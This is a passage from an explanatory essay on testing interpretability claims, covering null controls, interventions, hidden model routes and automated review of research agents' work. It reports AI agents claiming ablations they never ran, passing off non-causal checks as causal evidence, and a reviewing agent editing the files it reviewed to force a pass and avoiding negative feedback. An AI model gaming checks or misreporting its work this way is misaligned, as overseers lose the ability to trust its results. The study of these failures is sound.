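This formula doesn't include the map, so CKA is the same whether the map is good or bad. When the team randomly rotated a fitted map, the median *R*² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, much worse than always predicting the mean, while CKA stayed at 0.61. The descriptive test accepted 12 of 20 fakes.

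The consequence test was an intervention in which the team changed the first network's activity at one token, passed the change through the map into the second network, and compared how the two networks' predictions shifted. The shifts had a median correlation of 0.80 for genuine maps and about zero for fakes. With a threshold of 0.2, the intervention rejected all 20 fakes and accepted all four genuine maps. On protein language models, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 fakes, and adding the intervention removed them all.

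### Which features do what their labels say

Null controls were more reassuring for SAE features, at least at first. Researchers often label a feature with the concept that appears unusually often when the feature is active. If a word makes up 1% of all next words but 10% of next words when the feature is active, its enrichment is 10. One study accepted features with an enrichment above 4. It made four fake features for each of four SAEs, including random directions and real features with their numbers shuffled, and the test rejected all 16.

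These fakes were easy to detect. None scored above 1.2, while the real features from which the team made some of them scored between 137 and 187. By the study's own account, the list is a weak test.

The consequence test removed a feature's contribution and measured how much the model's prediction error rose on the labelled concept (Δ*C*) and everywhere else (Δ*E*). The score is

*S* = (Δ*C* − Δ*E*) / standard error of the difference.

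A feature counted as supported if *S* was above 1.96 and the error on the concept rose. For each feature, the team also tested up to three control features on the same concept. The controls came from the same layer and were active about as often and as strongly, but had different labels.

Of the 600 most enriched features, 405 had enough examples and a suitable control. Ablation supported the label for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment therefore gives some information about what a feature does, but more than half of the 405 features failed a direct test of their label.

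Some of those failures may be real effects that the test missed. To measure its sensitivity, the team removed directions that should strongly affect the prediction of each concept. In the larger model, removing them often harmed other predictions more than those of the concept, so the team could not validate the test there. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and ablation supported 40% of features and none of the controls. If the test detected 90% of real effects, about 0.40 / 0.90 = 44% of the features would have the role their label suggests. The true share could well be higher, because a typical feature probably has a weaker effect than those directions and is easier to miss.

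A second intervention, which activated features where they are normally inactive, supported 65%, but it had no matched controls. Counting support from either intervention raises the share to 70%. Treating the 191 features that were too rare to test as unsupported lowers the 45% to 31%. Of these, 118 shared one label, the "send" in "Townsend", a name that was frequent in one article and absent from the text set aside for the ablations.

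### One claim worked by hand

Path patching can test the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the name that appears only once, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". We run the model on a second sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", then patch the head's output from that run into the run on the original sentence. If the claim is right, the model's preference should move from "Mary" towards "Anna".

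For the null version, we make a change of the same size that is unrelated to names. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, creates its null by flipping signs at random, which keeps the magnitude of every number but removes its relation to what the component computed.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses lists of four invented numbers instead of 768 and ignores the model's final normalization step. The model scores a name by multiplying each entry in its internal list by the corresponding entry in the name's list and adding the products.

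| | List |
|---|---|
| "Mary" | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| "Anna" | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Head's output, Mary sentence | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Head's output, Anna sentence | (0, 1, 0, 2) |
| Change made by the swap | (−2, 1, −1, 2) |

The swap raises Anna's score by 1 + 2 = 3 and lowers Mary's by 2 + 1 = 3, so the preference moves by 6. There are 16 ways to choose the signs of the change. Only the real one moves the preference by 6, while two move it by 4, three by 2 and four by nothing, and the other six move it the other way by matching amounts. With only four numbers, a random choice of signs would match the real result one time in 16, so the result is not very convincing. With 768 numbers, a chance match would be extremely rare.

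The claim would be doubtful if the flipped versions moved the preference about as far as the real one, because then any disturbance of that size would have a similar effect. It would also be doubtful if the swap raised "Peter", a name in neither sentence, as much as "Anna", which would suggest that the head only signals that a name comes next.

A closer alternative explanation, which would pass both checks, is that the head might copy whichever name comes first. In these sentences, that is also the name that appears once. To tell the two explanations apart, we can start with "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and again swap in the output from a version with "Anna" in place of "Mary". The original claim predicts a move towards "Anna". The alternative predicts almost no change, because "John" comes first in both versions.

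Wang and colleagues tested a consequence of their whole account of the circuit, in which the model discards names that occur twice. If the account is right, repeating the correct name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition but weaker evidence about which heads detect it, and the team notes that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

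### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can produce a correct result and still explain it wrongly. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studied this in a particle-physics simulation where the true explanation was known. Agents had to find out whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice could distinguish muons from electrons. In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini models, the agent's result held up on its own data, but its explanation contradicted those data or went beyond what they supported.

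Three agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper early burst of light than muons. They had measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration, which at 10 metres was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the duration, so the others fell within its first quarter. The share arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons had the sharper burst. By 25 metres, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both.

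Eulig gave five of the agents a false hint, and all five rejected it after looking at the data. But one then defended its chosen measure with three claims that its own tables refuted. A five-step procedure that told agents to challenge their conclusions did not reliably prevent such failures. None occurred in five runs with Claude, but they occurred in both runs with Gemini.

Eulig proposes a short check that uses the agent's explanation to predict which way a result will go under a condition the agent didn't use as support, then compares the prediction with data for that condition. This flagged four of the seven cases. The other three needed a recomputation with a measure already known to be sound, which would not exist for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so flagging all seven cases doesn't establish a detection rate. Passing the checks also doesn't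 confirm an explanation.

The check carries over easily to interpretability. An agent that has explained an attention head using sentences about shops and drinks should have to predict what the head does when a sentence contains three names, or when nobody in it gives anyone anything.

An agent may respond to a failed check by weakening its claim. For example, "Head 9.9 affects some names in some sentences" would pass almost any test but be nearly uninformative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* calls these changes vacuous repairs and recommends adding them to the list of fakes, though it has not tried this. They resemble the vacuous theorems that Lean accepts.

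### Five principles for inferring a mechanism

An experiment can also support a narrower claim than the one researchers draw from it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, borrow from neuroscience to separate the steps. Their five principles, applied here to name copying, are:

1. Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A head may be the wrong unit if several heads, or a few features, do the copying together.
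2. Distinguish information that is present from information the network uses. A researcher may be able to read "John occurs twice" from the activity at some layer even if no later layer depends on it.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablation can show that head 9.9 matters without showing that it copies.
4. Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation. Knowing what each head does leaves open which heads depend on which.
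5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit of explanation. The same algorithm may survive in a larger model even though different heads carry it out.

The results of all five depend on how researchers measure. In activation patching, for example, the choice of score and altered sentence can change the result.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the planning period ended. Either half could keep the plan and restore the other, which silencing one half at a time would not have revealed.

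The principles help sort evidence. For instance, SAE enrichment is evidence about whether information is present, and ablation is evidence about whether the network uses it. But the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, and nobody has tested whether researchers or agents who follow them make fewer mistakes.

### States the network never reaches

An intervention is informative about how a network normally works only if the altered network still works in roughly the same way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily interventions can break this condition. Suppose a layer's normal activity, reduced to two numbers, always lies within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. A patch that takes the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1,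 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues found similar shifts with three common kinds of intervention in real models.

This is often harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but it may activate a route the network never normally uses and still produce the expected answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden routes to four language models to measure how well researchers could notice when an intervention succeeds through a route the model does not normally use. The routes stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen then turned the routes off to find which successful interventions had depended on them.

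Measuring how far the altered activity lies from normal activity did not expose interventions that succeeded through a hidden route. On a task about "he" and "she", the common distance measures did worse than guessing, because these false successes tended to lie closer to normal activity than genuine ones. A better method held later neurons within their normal range and measured how much of the intervention's effect on the answer disappeared. It identified most of the false successes when individual neurons had left their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

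Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially prone to the problem. Distributed alignment search is trained to find a direction whose replacement changes the answer. When it was trained on the same task, on models with the more visible kinds of hidden route, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those routes. An agent that tries many interventions and keeps the most effective could have the same problem.

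In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of this. That is encouraging for ordinary patching, but the same check detected at most 2.6% of the hidden routes that kept every neuron in its normal range. A restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B also produced suspicious successes, about 30% of them on a grammar task.

### Backups and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find the backup heads that take over when GPT-2 small's Name Movers are removed. This method scored 0.60 at separating the eight known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the Name Movers were removed raised the score to 0.94.

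The small drop after removing the Name Movers may have another cause. GPT-2 small also has heads that push against the right name, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition already exists in the intact model. As an invented example, suppose the Name Movers add 5 to the preference for "Mary" and the opposing heads cancel 60% of whatever they add, leaving 2. Removing the Name Movers then lowers the preference by only 2, although no other head has taken over their job. Both effects may be present in the same circuit, and we can't tell them apart from the size of the drop.

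Size-matched nulls can at least rule out the explanation that an effect depends only on the size of the disturbance. In the image model mentioned above, the compensation also depended on what the removed block had computed.

Interventions can also overstate a component's role. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing, but birds with permanent damage to the region recovered. The sudden change had disrupted other regions too. Suddenly ablating part of a network could similarly disturb later layers.

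### Several explanations for the same data

Even when a claim survives an intervention, the same evidence may also fit other explanations. The two circuits in the earlier XOR example, for instance, both matched their network perfectly. SAE features have a similar problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, these features are not the only way to split up a network's activity.

A useful control is to check whether random features give the same result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had gone through a common kind of fine-tuning. The signal was about 16 standard deviations from the noise between training runs. Random directions gave an equally strong signal, so the detection is real but is not evidence about the SAE's features. The study tried only one set of random directions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation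 via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter control, comparing labelled groups of features with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising the network itself, for example by scrambling its weights, and applying the same method to many scrambled copies. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* the number whose explanation scores at least as well as the real one, the estimated probability of such a score by chance is

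(1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If none of 99 scrambled copies of the network matches the real network's score, the p-value is 0.01. A method that finds equally convincing explanations in scrambled networks would get a p-value near 1, and its explanation of the real network would deserve no special trust. A low p-value shows only that the method scores higher on the real network than on nearly all the scrambled ones. It isn't evidence for one circuit over another that fits the real network equally well.

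### When choosing the test takes longest

Each of these tests takes far less time than a laboratory experiment. An ablation requires one more run of the model, which takes a fraction of a second for GPT-2 small, and a full set of controls can finish in minutes. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. At the A-Lab's pace of 21 recipes a day, that many experiments would take about 180 years, although one recipe yields far more information than one intervention.

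Running time contributes almost nothing to *c* in Ma's inequality, so *c* is mostly the time it takes to think of the claim's nearest rival and a result that would distinguish the two. Agents can help with this, but Eulig's agents often failed to compare their explanations with the decisive numbers in their own tables.

Speed also makes it easy to run tests until one of them passes. If each test wrongly supports an empty claim 5% of the time, an agent that runs 20 independent tests will get at least one false success with probability

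1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The usual protection is to fix the test and its failure condition in advance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did this for its SAE experiment and promised to withdraw the claim if the gap between features and controls could plausibly be zero. The team then made several changes to the analysis after seeing a first result of 46% against 7%, and disclosed them. The gap was large before and after the changes, so the main conclusion seems safe, but the exact figures deserve less confidence than if the team had kept to its original plan.

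The tests can be wrong too. Three earlier versions of the study's reconstruction test were faulty, though none gave an obviously wrong number. The team found the faults by running them on a reduction that discards nothing, which should have scored exactly 1 but did not.

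## Re-running interpretability research instead of reading it

The team found that study's faulty tests by running code, and someone who only read the study would probably have missed them. Reviewers of interpretability research can often rerun the experiments too, since the model, the data and the code are all files.

Chenhao Tan (2025), in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Its experiments run entirely on computers, toolkits for running them already exist, and researchers can test many of its claims by ablating parts of the network. Tan also thought that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing what they produced.

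His group's answer is execution-grounded review, which means running the code and data behind a report as well as reading the report. The reviewer needs access to the model, so outsiders can't review research on a company's private models this way.

### How MechEvalAgent reviews a project

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe the group's review system, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, ten from each of three sources:

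- **Replications.** An AI agent received the hypothesis of a published study and had to test it. One concerned the name-copying circuit, and another a network that outputs the largest of several numbers.
- **Open questions.** An agent investigated something without a known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm, or why it struggles to write a set number of words.
- **Human research.** These were the code repositories of published papers, including one on how models track characters' beliefs.

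Each project had to include a plan, the code, a guide to the code and a final report. For the human research, the team took the plan from the paper. Separate agents then checked three things.

In the coherence check, the agents look at whether the code follows the plan, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, and whether the report states how uncertain the results are.

To test reproducibility, an agent checks that the code runs and computes what it should. The same model then repeats the experiment in a new session, using the plan and the code but not the report, so that it can't copy the numbers or work backwards from them. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%.

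To test generalization, an agent looks for a new model or new data on which the finding should also hold. It gets up to three attempts, and one success is enough.

The agents answer 23 yes-or-no questions, a few of which don't apply to every project. The team ran the whole review three times and failed a project on a question if any run did. Three human experts answered the same questions, one expert per project, and reran the code themselves.

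### What the agents and the experts found

Many of the faults were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. One published repository had a notebook that wouldn't open because its file lacked closing brackets, which takes a minute to fix. Other faults affected the conclusions.

In the acronym replication, the research agent scored its circuit by a correlation and reported 0.66, using only the first 20 examples. It didn't explain this choice or mention it in the report. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions, used the full dataset, and got 0.72. The full dataset gave a better result here, but an unexplained subset could just as easily make a result look better than it is. The human expert found no problem with this project.

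In the replication on name copying, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the circuit it had found. On its own, that circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favored the wrong one. The circuit from the 2022 study kept 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent was relying on its memory of the published work.

Another agent claimed to have found a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but in its own control experiment, ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

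*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, reports that agents claimed to have run ablation studies when the code contained none, and presented checks that involved no intervention as causal evidence. In Tan's example, the "validation" code only looked up whether a component was on the agent's own list, so every listed component would pass whatever the network did. A reviewer who read only the text could not notice this.

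People made similar mistakes. The repository for a method of removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, including one that tested whether an attacker could undo the removal.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure. The human repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%).

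The 90% figure is not the share of findings that were wrong, because a missing package counts as a failure just as a wrong formula does. The scoring is also strict, since 11 reproducibility questions and three runs give each project 33 chances to fail. If each answer had a hypothetical 2% chance of being a false alarm, independently of the others, about half of all perfect projects would fail.

### How reliable the reviews were

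MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures (77%) that the experts found. It also reported 51 that they had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalization, which take people the longest to check. In one case it corrected an expert who had criticised an agent for switching models without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only because the first model had failed to load.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many failures nobody noticed. If MechEvalAgent caught 77% of all failures, the same share as it caught of the ones the experts found, then the 118 it reported imply a total of about 153. The experts and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so about 15 would have gone unnoticed. The true number would be higher if some failures are hard for both to spot, and lower if some of the 51 that only MechEvalAgent reported aren't real. At least a few are debatable, because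 the experts and MechEvalAgent often disagreed about whether repeated code counts as redundant.

The team also reports that MechEvalAgent's answers agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. But the experts answered between 600 and 650 questions, so if each of the 87 failures they found corresponds to one question, a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. That reviewer would have caught none of the failures, so the 67 out of 87 that MechEvalAgent caught is better evidence than its agreement rate.

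To test how much running code helps, the team tried two restricted versions of the reviewer. One read only the final report, and the other could read all the files but not run anything. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, worse than a coin toss. Both versions tended to give failing marks to whatever they couldn't check, especially generalization. A more lenient version would have agreed more often, so the drop is partly due to how they treated missing evidence. Still, neither could replace a reviewer that ran the experiments.

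### The human cost of checking a finding

The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. Replications took 1.0 hours, open-ended projects 2.3, and human repositories 3.35. If agents produced 100 findings a day, checking them all would take

100 × 2.2 = 220 hours, or 27.5 working days of eight hours.

A laboratory that produced a hundred findings a day would need 28 experts to review them full time, or 42 if every finding were as complicated as the published ones. That rate is plausible, since five of Anthropic's automated researchers tried about 150 methods for a single problem within two days.

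MechEvalAgent typically took less than half an hour to evaluate an agent's project and about an hour to evaluate a human-written repository. At half an hour each, 100 findings would take 50 hours, which three copies running in parallel could finish in a day.

Experts would still have to check the failures MechEvalAgent reports. Sending them every project with a failure would save almost nothing, because nearly every project has one. It would be better to send only the specific failures, and MechEvalAgent reported about four per project. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each one (again an invented figure), 100 projects would take about eight working days instead of 27.5. But nobody would then be looking for the failures MechEvalAgent misses, and it missed 20 of the 87 failures that experts found.

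One of those 20 was in a project on how models process instructions in different languages. The research agent reported that a neuron had a support value of +0.13, as if this were an average over the whole task. An expert noticed that it came from the translation part alone.

### What a successful rerun leaves open

The evidence for MechEvalAgent has some clear weaknesses. All three experts were among the paper's authors. Only one reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed, and the NeurIPS trials suggest they could differ quite a lot. The experts rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but independent raters might have been less generous.

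In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Bai and colleagues also found that the agent tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguous questions as a reason to pass a project. They think this is partly why its answers sometimes differed between runs.

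The generalization check is fairly weak. Suppose a false finding would appear to hold on 20% of new models by luck. With three attempts, the agent would find at least one success 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. In some cases the agent checked only something very general, such as whether the early layers of another model play a similar role, which the experts considered insufficient.

The biggest limitation of a rerun is that a result can be reproducible while its interpretation is wrong. Rerunning Moghadasi and Ghaderi's search on the same 300 sentences should again put the "cryptographic keys" feature first, but that would not be evidence that encryption has anything to do with the model's mistakes. They discovered the problem through an ablation and new sentences.

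### How independent the reviewer is

MechEvalAgent runs on the same model as the agent whose experiment it repeats, so the two may share mistakes, such as misunderstanding a metric. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that independence comes in degrees, and that researchers should state what differed between the original work and the check instead of counting reviewers. A second study of the claim that head 9.9 copies names could change any of the following.

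| What changes | Example | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The same model repeats the work without seeing the report | Conclusions copied from the report |
| Model | Another company's model repeats the work | Mistakes specific to the first model |
| Data | New names and sentence patterns | A finding that holds only for the chosen sentences |
| Method | Path patching instead of ablation | An effect of one kind of intervention |
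| People | Another group decides what "copies" means | Assumptions that the first group never questioned |

A new session alone seems to help a model review its own work very little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that Claude had written. Claude found them about as well in the original conversation as in a new one.

Changing the model has more effect, but different models still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. Review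 by the strongest models available may therefore miss errors that those models share.

One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent reviewers a panel is worth. If a panel has *n* members and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the answer is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models like these could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Panels of human annotators scored higher on the same measure, between 4.0 and 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten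 judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

Reviews by two different models can still catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The study has only one author, and some of its records for Claude are incomplete.

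The results for code are also mixed. According to *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs rose 18.1 percentage points after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them, and 12.9 points after GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. But Claude's programs got worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models review one another's code, and none was good enough to serve as a check. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

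These studies mostly concern models that give an opinion on a text or a program. Running an experiment gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. A reviewer that shared all the research agent's habits would still have got 0.72 for the acronym circuit if it ran the experiment on the full dataset. Shared mistakes probably matter more in choosing which experiments to run and in interpreting the results.

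For interpretability, changing the data or the method is therefore probably the best use of limited effort. Either change usually needs only a few more runs, and both have exposed problems in earlier examples. New sentences revealed the problem with "cryptographic keys", and path patching supported the role of the Name Movers even though ablating all of them had barely changed the answer. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a reviewer built on a different model catches more errors in interpretability research. Bai and colleagues used only Claude Code and suggest combining several models in future work.

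### How machine-learning conferences check results

Past attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers suggest how to interpret a failed rerun. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using their original code. It then tested whether AI agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. When the code, data and trained model were public, the best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers. It succeeded on 27% when it had to train the model itself, and no agent did better than 15% when there was no code.

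The team had checked that everything needed for the 41% group was available, which means many of the failures came from the agents. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most agents stopped early. The test didn't include the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would probably do better. Interpretability research has an advantage here because much of it uses public, pretrained models.

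*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a practical way to separate real problems from harmless ones. Before the 2026 STAI-X conference, authors filled in a form for each table and figure, stating which command should reproduce it, how closely the numbers should match, and what the code couldn't reproduce. An agent then checked 133 results from 36 papers. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 needed no action from the authors, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would have taken too long. Three of the 48 successful checks revealed a problem. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors and closed all of them after clarifications or repairs, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

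If the same proportion held in interpretability, about four out of five failed reruns would need no correction. A form like this would be easy to add to MechEvalAgent's checks, and an author who had to write "first 20 examples only" might reconsider that choice.

A much larger effort followed ICML 2026. According to Plushcap's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a summary of a post by Hugging Face, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers had to withdraw one claim that a paper was wrong, because the rerun had compared running times in different units. Having several teams attempt the same paper helps find such mistakes,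 and cheap agents make this affordable.

NeurIPS took a slower approach in 2026. Its reproducibility track grew out of a yearly challenge that Joelle Pineau started in 2018, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes it as the first official venue for reproducibility work at a major machine-learning conference. A study must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the track's committee then mostly checks that it fits. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers papers published since 2025 and welcomes failed reproductions and studies that use AI tools.

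The track gives researchers a reason to spend months on someone else's result, even though the field usually favors new methods. But researchers choose which papers to examine after publication, so most findings will never be examined this way. The track would suit an interpretability claim that many people rely on, such as the name-copying circuit, much better than one of a hundred findings produced in a day.
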